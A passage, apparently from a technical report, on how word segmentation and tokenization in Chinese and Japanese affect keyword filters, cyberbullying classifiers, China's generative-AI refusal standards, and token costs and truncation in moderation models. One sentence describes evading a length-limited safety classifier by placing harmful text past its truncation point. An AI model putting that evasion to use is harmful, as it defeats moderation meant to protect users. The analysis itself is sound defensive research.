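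A segmenter can supply the missing boundaries. If it divides the phrase into 24 / 口 / 交换机, none of the words is 口交, so the filter raises no false alarm. But if the segmenter's dictionary contains both 口交 and 交换机, left-to-right maximum matching wrongly takes 口交 first and leaves 换 and 机 over, while right-to-left matching takes 交换机 first and avoids the mistake.

A filter that compares whole words misses a banned term whenever the segmenter splits it or joins it to its neighbors. New slang is most likely to be missed, since even the best segmenters in the SIGHAN contests did much worse on unknown words than on known ones. Correct segmentation can also hide a term. If the segmenter treats 强奸犯 ("rapist") as one word, a filter that has only 强奸 ("rape") on its list misses it.

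One remedy is to add the banned terms to the segmenter's dictionary. Nitta, Masui and colleagues did this for Japanese in *Detecting Cyberbullying Entries on Informal School Websites Based on Category Relevance Maximization*. They observed that harmful words are often new coinages or altered spellings that standard analyzers don't recognize, and added 255 of them to their analyzer's dictionary. This only works for words someone has already noticed, and a new entry can cause wrong divisions elsewhere, as 口交 does under left-to-right matching.

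If two filters use the same list and the segmenter only divides the text, every whole-word match is also a substring match. Comparing whole words can therefore remove flags but never add any, so recall stays the same or falls. Precision usually rises. Suppose that 100 messages contain the characters of a banned term, 80 because the writer used the term and 20 by accident. With invented error rates, the results might be:

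| Filter | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | 80 | 20 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Whole word, familiar term | 72 | 2 | 97.3 | 90.0 | 93.5 |
| Whole word, new slang | 40 | 2 | 95.2 | 50.0 | 65.6 |

Segmentation improves F1 for the familiar term but sharply lowers it for the slang term. An operator could use both filters, blocking only the messages that both flag and sending human reviewers those that only the substring filter flags. For the slang term, reviewers would then see 58 messages, 40 of them harmful.

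Published results for keyword lists don't separate errors caused by word boundaries from errors caused by gaps in the lists. *Brute-Force Sentence Pattern Extortion from Harmful Messages for Cyberbullying Detection* (Ptaszynski, Lempa and colleagues, 2019) describes a Japanese keyword system from 2010 with about 60% precision and about 35% recall. Its developers had to collect variant spellings by hand.

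Zhu (2020), in *Research on sensitive content recognition for chat robot*, used machine learning and a list of sensitive words to clean Chinese question-and-answer text from the web. Zhu reports a recall of 80%, with 60% of the acceptable text kept. If 100 of 1,000 texts were sensitive, this would mean 80 correct flags and 360 false ones, a precision of 18%. Losing that much acceptable text may be tolerable when preparing training data, but hardly when moderating people's messages.

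### Bullying on Japanese school forums

Japanese verbs and adjectives have many endings, so a search for 殺す ("kill") misses 殺した ("killed"). Segmenters such as MeCab can improve recall by also converting each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that one entry on the list covers all the forms.

Ptaszynski and colleagues compared words, lemmas and other units in an experiment on online bullying. Their data came from Internet Patrol, a manual search of websites for harmful posts that Japanese school staff and members of parent-teacher associations began in 2007. Patrol members had labeled 2,998 posts from unofficial school websites and forums, following instructions from the education ministry. Ptaszynski and colleagues report 1,490 harmful and 1,508 harmless posts, but Nitta and colleagues give the numbers the other way round. The ministry's definition of harmful posts included those revealing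 personal information, so a list of insults would not have caught every harmful post.

The researchers prepared the posts in nine ways, using MeCab and CaboCha, a program that groups words into phrases. Their example, 今日はなんて気持ちいい日なんだ！ ("What a pleasant day it is today!"), becomes 今日 / は / なんて / 気持ちいい / 日 / なんだ / ！ when divided into words and 今日は / なんて / 気持ちいい / 日なんだ！ when divided into phrases.

Instead of a handwritten list, their classifier used patterns of up to six units that occurred at least twice in the training posts. Some versions allowed gaps between the units. In the basic version, each pattern had this weight:

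weight = 2 × (occurrences in harmful posts / all occurrences − 0.5)

A pattern that occurred nine times in harmful posts and three times in harmless ones had a weight of 0.5. The program added up the weights of the patterns in a post and flagged the post if the total exceeded a threshold. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They also tested standard classifiers, including a linear support vector machine, which learned a weight for each unit separately. The best F1 scores for six of the nine preparations were:

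| Units | Pattern classifier | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas with parts of speech | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| Words with parts of speech | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| Lemmas | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Words as written | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| Parts of speech only | 67.7 | 56.3 |
| Phrases | 65.8 | 59.7 |

Lemmas scored 1.2 points higher than the original word forms with the pattern classifier and 5.0 points higher with the support vector machine. The 1.2-point difference is weak evidence because the pattern scores are the highest across 14 versions of the classifier and many thresholds.

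Phrases clearly did worse. The pattern classifier scored 65.8, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 49%, the same as flagging every post. Of the 13,960 phrases in the posts, 11,389 were distinct, so most occurred only once and could not help with a new post. Lemmas repeated far more often, with only 6,103 distinct ones among 36,412. With so little training data, using units longer than a word was a serious handicap. The experiment can't show how much harm MeCab's mistakes did, because none of the nine preparations used characters without a segmenter.

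The scores would also be lower on a real forum, where fewer posts are harmful. Nitta and colleagues checked 2,222 posts on three school forums in January 2012 and found that 265 (12%) were bullying. The best pattern classifier had a precision of 80.7% when half of the posts were harmful. At the same error rates on these forums, its precision would be about 37%.

Some insults contain no harmful word. Nitta and colleagues give the example 性格が悪い ("has a bad personality"), in which neither "personality" nor "bad" is harmful alone. A filter that lists the whole expression would miss the same insult in a different word order. Nitta and colleagues therefore scored pairs of grammatically related words by how often they appeared on web pages together with known harmful words.

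### Keyword lists in China's rules

Keyword lists are still used alongside language models, and official documents in China set a minimum size for them. One is TC260-003, the technical document mentioned earlier, titled *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260). The other is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has the same title and is from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 2025).

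| | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Released February 29, 2024 | Issued April 25, 2025; in force November 1, 2025 |
| Size of keyword list | At least 10,000 (recommended) | At least 10,000 (informative appendix) |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% (required) | At least 95% (informative appendix) |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% (required) | At most 5% (informative appendix) |

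Both documents call for at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks classed as violations of "socialist core values", ranging from subversion to pornography, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can decide how to distribute the other 7,500. Both also call for updating the list at least once a week, which gives providers a chance to add new slang.

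Providers have some leeway on the keyword figure. Under TC260's assessment rules, a provider could ignore a recommended clause and still meet the requirements overall. The 2025 standard puts both the keyword figure and the refusal thresholds in an appendix of reference methods. Its main text contains no percentages, only an instruction to refuse clearly extreme questions and answer all others. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

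To measure refusals, a provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of harmful questions and at least 300 from a bank of acceptable ones. If it draws exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the harmful questions and no more than 15 of the acceptable ones. The acceptable questions cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so they share vocabulary with the harmful ones. A service that refused every question containing a word on its keyword list might therefore refuse enough harmful questions but too many acceptable ones. In the 2025 standard, SAMR added that the question banks should cover every language the service supports, but it set no such condition for the keyword list.

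Providers must also check what users type, using methods such as keywords and classifiers. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard requires providers to check the generated text with keyword lists or similar technology. Neither document specifies whether a filter should match substrings or whole words, though the choice could affect whether a user is suspended. The 2024 document told providers to take measures such as suspending service after three harmful inputs in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers set the number. Under the 2024 rule, a provider using a substring filter without human review could suspend a customer for asking three questions in a row about a 24口交换机.

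## Token counts in Chinese and Japanese, and what they do to a moderator

A keyword filter searches characters or words, but a safety classifier built on a language model reads tokens. The classifier can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, and its operator often pays for each one. If a Japanese message takes twice as many tokens as its English translation, the classifier may reach its limit halfway through. The likelihood of this depends on the tokenizer, and several common ways of measuring tokenizers exaggerate the problem for Chinese and Japanese.

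### Measuring one sentence in different ways

Besides fertility (tokens per word) and the token premium (tokens relative to the English translation), two other measures are common:

- characters per token = characters / tokens
- bytes per token = bytes in UTF-8 / tokens

The small vocabulary built earlier divides 美國會不同意 ("the US will disagree") into four tokens, 美 / 國會 / 不 / 同意. Suppose that the same tokenizer also had English entries and gave "the US will disagree" one token per word. The measures would then give very different impressions of how well it handles Chinese:

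| Measure | Chinese | English | Chinese compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility, counting real words | 4 / 3 = 1.33 | 4 / 4 = 1.00 | 1.3 times worse |
| Fertility, dividing at spaces | 4 / 1 = 4.00 | 4 / 4 = 1.00 | 4 times worse |
| Characters per token | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 20 / 4 = 5.0 | 3.3 times worse |
| Bytes per token | 18 / 4 = 4.5 | 20 / 4 = 5.0 | 1.1 times worse |
| Token premium | 4 / 4 = 1.00 | 1.00 by definition | the same |

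Both versions take up four tokens of a classifier's limit. Only the premium reflects this, because it is the only measure that compares texts with the same content. But it requires a translation, which most texts don't have, so researchers who want to compare many languages often use one of the other measures.

### Words of 60 characters

In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) measured 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages and counted any text between two spaces as a word. GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 1.63 tokens per word in English and 91.1 in Japanese, 56 times as many. But it averaged about 0.7 Japanese characters per token, so these "words" must have been about 60 characters long, which is a long phrase or a whole sentence. Gemma 2's tokenizer leads to the same estimate, with 37.0 tokens per "word" and 1.6 characters per token.

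The figure of 91.1 therefore depends mostly on how rarely Japanese writers use spaces. Two tokenizers can still be compared on the same Japanese text, because the word count is the same for both. Gemma 2's tokenizer needed 59% fewer tokens than GPT-2's, which is a real improvement.

Dividing at spaces also spoils another of Chiu's measures, single-token retention, which is the share of words that a tokenizer keeps whole. GPT-2's tokenizer scored 0.32 on Chinese, and Gemma 2's, the best of the 24, scored only 0.45. But GPT-2's tokenizer usually needs more than one token for a single Chinese character, so the "words" it kept whole can hardly have been Chinese words. They were more likely numbers, punctuation marks and Latin letters that stood between spaces.

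Counting real words gives much lower figures. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, report 2.4 tokens per Chinese word and 1.4 per English word in *The Little Prince*, using the tokenizer of XLM-R, an older multilingual model. These figures don't give the premium for Chinese, because a Chinese translation can have more or fewer words than the English version. Fertility, the number of tokens per word, also depends on what counts as a word. When a tokenizer cuts 国立国語研究所, the name of the Japanese language institute, into four tokens, its fertility is 4 if the name counts as one long unit and 1 if it counts as four short ones.

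### Counting characters instead

*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) divides the number of tokens by the number of characters in Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which avoids having to define a word. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, so the average token holds about 1.5 characters. Google's Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or 2.7 characters per token. A Thai character may be a single consonant or vowel sign, while a Chinese character is usually a whole morpheme, so these figures don't show that Gemma 3 handles Thai better than Kimi K2 handles Chinese.

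Gubler warns against such comparisons between languages for this reason and because UTF-8 uses more bytes for some scripts than for others. The test used two megabytes of text per language, which is about 2 million English letters but only about 700,000 Chinese characters.

Comparing tokenizers within one language avoids both problems. On the Chinese sample, Kimi K2's tokenizer used 42,000 different tokens and GPT-2's used 6,500, so Kimi K2 has far more entries that are useful for Chinese. Total vocabulary size matters less. Gemma 3 has 262,145 entries and Kimi K2 has 163,842, but Moonshot devoted more of Kimi K2's entries to Chinese, Japanese and Korean. As a result, text in other languages takes more tokens. Averaged over all the natural languages in the test, each token covered 3.19 bytes with Kimi K2's tokenizer and 4.30 with Gemma 3's.

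Comparing costs across scripts by character count is also misleading. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, sent 100 sentences per language to recent commercial and open models and recorded the input token counts each provider reported. Chinese, Japanese and Korean took about 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. The sentences weren't translations of each other, and Burkert and colleagues caution that processing the same content in Chinese costs substantially less than these figures suggest.

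The tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows how large the difference can be. In Chiu's Wikipedia articles, it averaged 5.15 characters per token in English, 1.9 in Chinese and 1.5 in Japanese. Per character, Chinese therefore took 2.7 times as many tokens as English, and Japanese 3.4 times as many. But the measure that matters to a moderator is the number of tokens needed for the same content. On translations of a single document, described below, Chinese took only 0.84 times as many tokens as English, and Japanese 1.45 times as many.

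Chiu also publishes a ratio called parity, which is supposed to compare a language's tokens per character with English. The published values don't match the figures for characters per token. For DeepSeek-V3 in Japanese, Chiu gives parity as 4.1, but dividing the English figure of 5.15 characters per token by the Japanese figure of 1.5 gives 3.4. Differences like this would arise if the Japanese sample was longer than the English one and the ratio didn't correct for it.

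### Premiums on translated text

Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and Bibi made the first broad measurement of premiums in 2023, in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. They found premiums of up to 15, as Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, reports. Câmara then measured newer tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The results for Chinese, Japanese and, for comparison, German were:

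| Tokenizer | Chinese | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 1.85 | 2.40 | 1.98 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 1.52 | 2.40 | 1.72 |
| OpenAI cl100k (2023) | 1.70 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| OpenAI o200k (2024) | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 0.90 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.84 | 1.45 | 1.54 |

Japanese needed between 45% and 158% more tokens than English across the six tokenizers. Chinese needed more tokens than English with the American and European tokenizers and fewer with the two Chinese ones. OpenAI roughly doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary between 2023 and 2024, and its ratio of Chinese to English tokens fell from 1.70 to 1.13.

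Japanese probably takes more tokens than Chinese for the same content, for two reasons. Japanese writers spell out particles and word endings in hiragana, which takes extra characters. The tokenizers also put fewer Japanese characters into each token. Chiu's figures for DeepSeek-V3 are 1.5 characters per token for Japanese and 1.9 for Chinese.

A shortage of Japanese text on the web can't be the main reason for the premium. Common Crawl is a public collection of web pages that developers often use for training. In a 2026 crawl, 5.72% of the pages were in Japanese and 5.98% in German, according to Burkert and colleagues. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, the Japanese premium was 1.91 and the German one only 1.28. With DeepSeek's tokenizer, the Japanese premium was slightly lower than the German one. Developers decide how much of each language goes into a tokenizer's training text, and that share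 can be larger or smaller than the language's share of the web.

The paper argues that buyers should care about premiums, and Câmara has a commercial interest in that argument. Câmara founded LUA Vision Tecnologia, a Brazilian company developing language models and a tokenizer meant to bring premiums close to 1. But the tokenizers and translations the paper used are public, so anyone can repeat the counts, and the Chinese and Japanese figures don't especially favor a Brazilian company.

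The choice of text is a more serious limitation. Câmara tested two Portuguese translations of the declaration with one tokenizer and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15, so the choice of translation can change a premium by about 6%. The declaration's legal language also differs from what moderators read. The Japanese version is full of formal kanji compounds such as 権利 ("right"), and a tokenizer probably has many of these as single entries. Slang, unusual spellings and emoji may break into more pieces, so the premium could be higher for a chat message than for the declaration.

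A low token count can also mean that the tokenizer failed. The tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, replaced up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with an "unknown" token. One such token can stand for a long string, which makes the count misleadingly low. Câmara left these results out. Messages would easily fit within the length limit of a moderator built on this tokenizer, but much of their content would be lost.

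Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese weren't among the 31 languages, but the choice of tokenizer makes an even larger difference in each of them than in Chinese. In Chiu's test, GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 0.5 Thai characters per token, partly because its pre-tokenization rule breaks the text at vowel signs, while DeepSeek-V3's averaged 2.7. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text could cost roughly six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

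### How Claude's premium for Chinese disappeared

A premium is a ratio to the English token count, so it can fall because English takes more tokens. Anthropic changed the Claude tokenizer with the release of Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and stated that the same input could now produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content.

Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted the tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with the old tokenizer, in Sonnet 4.6, and the new one, in Opus 4.7:

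| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Change | Old premium | New premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 3,347 | +42% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | +33% | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | +1% | 1.42 | 1.01 |

Claude once used 42% more tokens for Chinese text than for equivalent English text, but later used almost the same number for both. The gap closed because the English token count rose by 42%, while the Chinese count rose slightly.

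Willison didn't test Japanese. *opus 4.7* (2026), a short post on a personal blog, covers 53 languages. It reports no change for Chinese, Japanese or Korean and an increase of 31% for English prose, but doesn't give the underlying counts. If Japanese counts stayed the same while English counts rose by 31% to 42%, the Japanese premium over English fell by 24% to 30%. The blogger suspects that Anthropic removed long English entries from the vocabulary, so text that used to take one long token now takes several short ones. That would fit the counts, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

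The increase for English can exceed the range Anthropic gave, as it does in Willison's figure for the declaration and in some measurements by the developer Abhishek Ray. The Decoder reports that Ray found an average increase of 32.5% for real content from Anthropic's coding tool and 47% for technical documentation.

At a constant price per token, a company that moderates Chinese messages with Claude pays about the same per message as before, while one that moderates English messages pays considerably more. Premiums are useful for comparing how two languages are treated, but judging whether Chinese moderation has improved requires the Chinese token counts themselves.

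### When a classifier runs out of room

Many small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, read at most 512 tokens. If a text is longer, the software commonly cuts off the rest, which is called truncation. Suppose that an English text takes 400 tokens, and apply Câmara's premiums to its translations:

| Text | Premium | Tokens | Share that the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 400 | 100% |
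| Japanese, OpenAI 2023 | 2.58 | 1,032 | 50% |
| Japanese, OpenAI 2024 | 1.91 | 764 | 67% |
| Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.45 | 580 | 88% |
| Chinese, OpenAI 2023 | 1.70 | 680 | 75% |
| Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 336 | 100% |

The English text fits, but the classifier would miss half of the Japanese translation with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer and the last 68 tokens with DeepSeek's. The Chinese translation would fit with room to spare. A real classifier has its own tokenizer, so these premiums only illustrate the range.

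Dividing the limit by the premium gives the longest text that fits, measured in English tokens. The result is 198 tokens at a premium of 2.58, 353 at 1.45 and 610 at 0.84. Most comments and chat messages are shorter than all of these, so they won't be truncated. Long posts, stories and chatbot answers are more likely to be. Truncation is even rarer with guard models built on recent language models, which can usually take thousands of tokens, though a long conversation can fill even a large limit.

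Truncation lowers recall because the classifier can't flag text it doesn't read. Suppose each text has one harmful sentence, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and the classifier catches 80% of the harmful sentences it reads. Recall is then 80% for the English texts, 71% for the Japanese texts at a premium of 1.45, and 40% at a premium of 2.58. A user who knows about the limit can evade the classifier by putting the harmful part past it.

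The operator can avoid truncation by dividing a long text into overlapping windows and flagging the text if any window looks harmful. With windows of 512 tokens that overlap by 64, the Japanese text of 1,032 tokens needs three windows and the English text needs one. This restores much of the lost recall, but a false alarm on any one of the three windows flags the whole text. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 5.9% of harmless three-window texts. Japanese users would then face nearly three times as many false alarms as English users, even if the classifier were equally accurate on individual windows in both languages.

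### Cost and delay

Providers usually charge by the token, so a premium of 2.58 makes a Japanese text 2.58 times as expensive to process as the same text in English. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, a million messages that each take 100 tokens in English would cost $100 in English and $258 in Japanese.

The difference is often smaller in practice because a general-purpose model also needs instructions. Burkert and colleagues note that deployed systems frequently give these in English even when the content is in another language. If the operator sends a 1,000-token English moderation policy with each message, the totals are $1,100 for English and $1,258 for Japanese, a difference of 14%, and the length of the policy matters much more than the premium.

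Ren, Shen and colleagues observed something similar in programming in *Mythbuster* (2026). They gave three models 50 software tasks with descriptions in English or Chinese. With Chinese descriptions, the models used 0.98 to 1.28 times as many prompt tokens over the whole task as with English ones. These figures aren't tokenizer premiums, because most of what a model reads during these tasks is code, and the number of steps it takes can also change.

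Extra tokens also cause delay. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with others in the text. If a model compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so 1,032 tokens require about 6.7 times as many comparisons as 400. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. On short messages, the extra time may be too small for users to notice, but it reduces how many messages one machine can check per second.

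The delay is easier to notice when the model writes, because it produces text one token at a time. A Japanese answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as many steps. A classifier that only outputs "harmful" or "harmless" avoids this, but one that writes its reasoning in Japanese before deciding does not. An operator with a fixed time limit or budget may respond by using a smaller classifier or checking only some of the messages. Either choice could make Japanese moderation worse, even if the extra tokens had no effect on how well a model reads.

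### Do token counts predict how well models perform?

Across 22 models and six English benchmarks, Chiu found no statistically significant correlation between any tokenizer measure and the models' scores after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence about other languages, because all the tokenizers handle English well and differ only slightly.

The results were different for MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Chiu used the scores of seven models in 11 languages, including Chinese and Japanese, which gave 77 combinations. The statistical model was:

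score = average level + effect of the tokenizer measure + effect of model size + adjustment for the individual model

The adjustment accounts for some models being better than others in every language. A language with single-token retention one standard deviation higher scored 5.7 points higher. For characters per token, the difference was 5.0 points. Fertility had a weaker effect of 1.3 points in the expected direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

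This correlation is consistent with the premise that models read text less well when it is split into more tokens, but it could also appear if the splitting did no harm, because languages with plenty of training text tend to get more vocabulary entries and models also learn them better. Chiu used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough estimate of its training data. Controlling for this reduced the effect of single-token retention from 5.7 to 4.3 points, which was still significant. Developers train on much more than Wikipedia, though, so the remaining 4.3 points may still partly reflect the amount of training data.

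Another comparison used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which share one tokenizer and one mixture of training data. For each tenfold increase in size, scores rose by 34.9 points in English and 25.8 points in Hindi. Languages with higher single-token retention generally gained more. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but it did not vary the tokenizer. Using one model family rules out differences between families as the cause, but not the difference in how much English and Hindi text the models learned from.

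The strongest predictor relies on spaces to separate words, which is a further problem for Chinese and Japanese because they are written without them. Chiu repeated the analysis without Chinese, Japanese and Thai and got nearly the same result, so these languages didn't create the correlation, but the evidence for it therefore comes from the other languages. When Chiu left out one language at a time, the effect was largest without Japanese, at 6.0 points, which suggests that Japanese fits the pattern less well than most. Characters per token is also a doubtful predictor here, since it makes Chinese seem to need many tokens even when its premium is below 1. None of Chiu's measures compares the token counts of translated texts.

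Translation results also point to training data. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with each language's share of Common Crawl, on a logarithmic scale. On the 50 hardest sentences, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting scored 0.91 out of 1 for German, 0.88 for Japanese and 0.87 for both Chinese and Spanish. If many tokens per character seriously impaired reading, Chinese should have scored clearly lower than Spanish. But a round trip tests writing as well as reading, and one model's scores can't rule out a small effect.

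Ren and colleagues' results on programming tasks are weaker evidence in the same direction. GLM-5, a Chinese model, used 2% fewer prompt tokens with Chinese descriptions than with English ones, but it solved 55.1% of the tasks in Chinese and 64.6% in English. GPT-5.4 mini used 9% more tokens in Chinese and had a similar gap, solving 26.1% in Chinese and 36.0% in English. Chance could explain much of this, because there were at most 50 tasks per language and some Chinese attempts were missing.

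Better evidence requires models that differ only in their tokenizers, as Chiu acknowledges. Even then, a new tokenizer usually changes both the number of tokens and where words are cut. An experiment on refusals, described later, separates these effects by holding sequence length constant.

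## Do badly placed boundaries hurt text classification?

A classifier can process a whole Japanese message and still mislabel it because the tokenizer split it in the wrong places. Older experiments tested for this effect by giving the same small model words, characters or subword tokens. Newer ones compare larger models that differ only in their tokenizers. Both mostly used reviews, news articles and simple questions, but labeling a review as positive or negative is much the same kind of task as labeling a message as harmful or harmless.

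### Split words, split characters and overlong tokens

Tokens can depart from words in three ways, and well-known tokenizers produce all of them in Chinese:

| Fault | Text | Tokenizer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split word | 馬路 ("road") | mBERT | 馬, 路 |
| Split character | 馬路 ("road") | ByT5 | E9, A6, AC, E8, B7, AF |
| Overlong token | 在线观看 ("watch online") | GPT-4o | 在线观看 |

mBERT, the multilingual version of Google's BERT, treats every Chinese character as a separate token. ByT5, also from Google, reads one byte at a time. GPT-4o's vocabulary has a single entry for 在线观看, which consists of 在线 ("online") and 观看 ("watch"), as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, point out.

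Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, divided translated sentences into words and counted the tokens in each word. ByT5, which treats each byte as a token, used 5.00 tokens per Chinese word. At three bytes per character, the words must have averaged about 1.7 characters. GPT-2's tokenizer used 3.54 tokens per word, or about two per character, so it split most characters. Qwen-3's used only 1.21 and kept 84% of the words whole. Counting tokens within each word can't detect tokens that extend past the end of a word.

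Each fault makes a different demand on the model. Given 馬 ("horse") and 路 ("way"), it has to learn that together they mean "road". Given six bytes, it also has to learn which bytes form which character. If 在线观看 ("watch online") is one overlong token, its number is unrelated to the number for 观看 ("watch"), so the model has to learn the phrase separately from the words in it. One token can also combine two faults. If the writer of 美國會不同意 meant "the US will disagree" and a tokenizer produces 國會, that token contains half of 美國 ("the US") and all of 會 ("will").

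### Words against characters in Chinese

If split words were a serious problem, a model that receives Chinese one character at a time should do badly, since it gets a boundary in the middle of every longer word. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*, tested this on five classification tasks. They trained one version of a small neural network on characters and another on words from Jieba, a popular Chinese segmenter, and tuned the settings of each separately. The accuracy on the test texts was:

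| Task | Labels | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (ChinaNews) | 7 | 91.80 | 91.85 |
| News topics (Ifeng) | 5 | 85.95 | 84.86 |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 92.05 | 91.89 |
| Product reviews, number of stars | 5 | 54.18 | 53.37 |
| Restaurant reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 78.76 | 78.40 |

Characters did better on four of the five tasks and were 0.05 points behind on the fifth. All five had large training sets, ranging from 720,000 to 3.6 million texts. On a task with only 100,000 training examples, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the advantage of characters grew to 2.9 points (82.19 against 79.29). Labeled safety data is usually scarce, so the smaller dataset is probably the better guide to moderation.

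Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to how rare most words are. When they divided the Penn Chinese Treebank with Jieba, they got 615,194 words, of which 50,266 were distinct. Almost half of the distinct words (48.7%) occurred only once, and these made up 4.0% of the text. A network can't learn much about a word from one example. A network that keeps all the rare words has many more numbers to adjust and tends to memorize its training texts, but replacing those words with an "unknown" symbol loses their meaning.

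The character version did best when it dropped characters below a frequency threshold of 5, which left 1,432 characters. The word version did best with a threshold of 50, which left 1,355 words. Both needed a typical unit to appear about 70 to 80 times, which for words meant discarding most of the vocabulary. Meng and colleagues also removed sentences containing unknown words, and the gap between the two versions narrowed as they removed more.

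Unknown words hurt accuracy more when the kind of text changed. Meng and colleagues trained both versions on restaurant reviews and tested them on product reviews. The word version labeled 81.28% of the reviews correctly, and 11.79% of the sentences contained a word unknown to it. The character version labeled 83.33% correctly, and only 0.56% of the sentences contained an unknown character. Moderators face a similar change whenever users invent slang or a company applies its classifier to a new forum.

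Splitting text into whole words can also hide a connection between two texts. Jieba treated 利息费用 ("interest expense") as one word, so the network failed to match it with 利息 ("interest") in another question. The character version could match the two shared characters directly. Keyword filters that match only whole words miss banned terms inside longer words for the same reason.

Splitting every word into characters did not hurt these classifiers and often helped them. The networks were small and learned only from the training texts, unlike today's language models. Meng and colleagues tested subword tokens only in English-to-Chinese translation, where subwords scored 41.44 BLEU, words 39.69 and characters 42.36.

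### Japanese analyzers combined with subword tokens

BERT-style models learn from large amounts of unlabeled text before anyone trains them to classify. Fujii, Shibata and colleagues (2023), in *How do different tokenizers perform on downstream tasks in scriptio continua languages?*, tested whether word boundaries help such models in Japanese (*scriptio continua* is writing without spaces). They combined four morphological analyzers, including MeCab, with three subword methods: byte-pair encoding, the unigram method and WordPiece, which BERT uses. They also applied each subword method directly to undivided text. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a model with 125 million parameters and tested it on seven tasks, three of which are shown here:

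| Subword method | Analyzer first? | Product reviews (accuracy) | Question answering (F1) | Finding names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | yes | 95.4 to 95.6 | 89.9 to 90.2 | 83.5 to 85.1 |
| Byte-pair encoding | no | 95.4 | 88.7 | 62.9 |
| Unigram | yes | 95.4 to 95.6 | 89.5 to 89.9 | 83.0 to 84.1 |
| Unigram | no | 95.4 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| WordPiece | yes | 95.3 to 95.5 | 89.2 to 89.8 | 82.4 to 84.7 |
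| WordPiece | no | 85.5 | 10.1 | 0.0 |

WordPiece without an analyzer treats everything between two spaces as one word, and if it can't divide the whole word into known pieces, it replaces it with one "unknown" token. In Japanese, that "word" was usually an entire sentence, and 99.8% of the tokens in the training text were unknown. The model still labeled 85.5% of the reviews correctly, presumably because it gave all of them the more common label. This makes 85.5% a better baseline than 50% for judging the other scores.

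Models using byte-pair encoding or the unigram method classified reviews almost equally well with or without an analyzer. When the task was finding names, however, models using byte-pair encoding scored more than 20 points lower without one. The human annotators had marked names along word boundaries, so a token that joins the end of a name to the particle after it has no correct label. To classify a review, by contrast, a model can use evidence from anywhere in the text.

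Fujii and colleagues conclude that developers should use an analyzer for Japanese. Their averages support this but depend heavily on one task, finding names. With byte-pair encoding, the average over all seven tasks was 87.0 with MeCab and 83.3 with no analyzer. Without the name task, the gap falls from 3.7 points to less than 1. On this evidence, an analyzer would help moderators little if they need one label per message, but it could help a lot if they have to find personal information. The Japanese school patrols counted posts as harmful if they revealed such information.

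The subword method could still split words after the analyzers had segmented the text. In one example from Fujii and colleagues, 形態素 ("morpheme") becomes 形態 ("form") and 素 ("element"). Both parts are meaningful, which may be one reason why split words did so little damage.

### Tuning the cuts to the task

If a classifier's errors came from badly placed cuts, it should be possible to correct them by moving the cuts. Hiraoka and Iwakura (2023), in *Downstream Task-Oriented Neural Tokenizer Optimization with Vocabulary Restriction as Post Processing*, tried this with text from social media and shopping sites. Their method has four steps:

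1. Train a classifier with an ordinary tokenizer, then stop changing the classifier.
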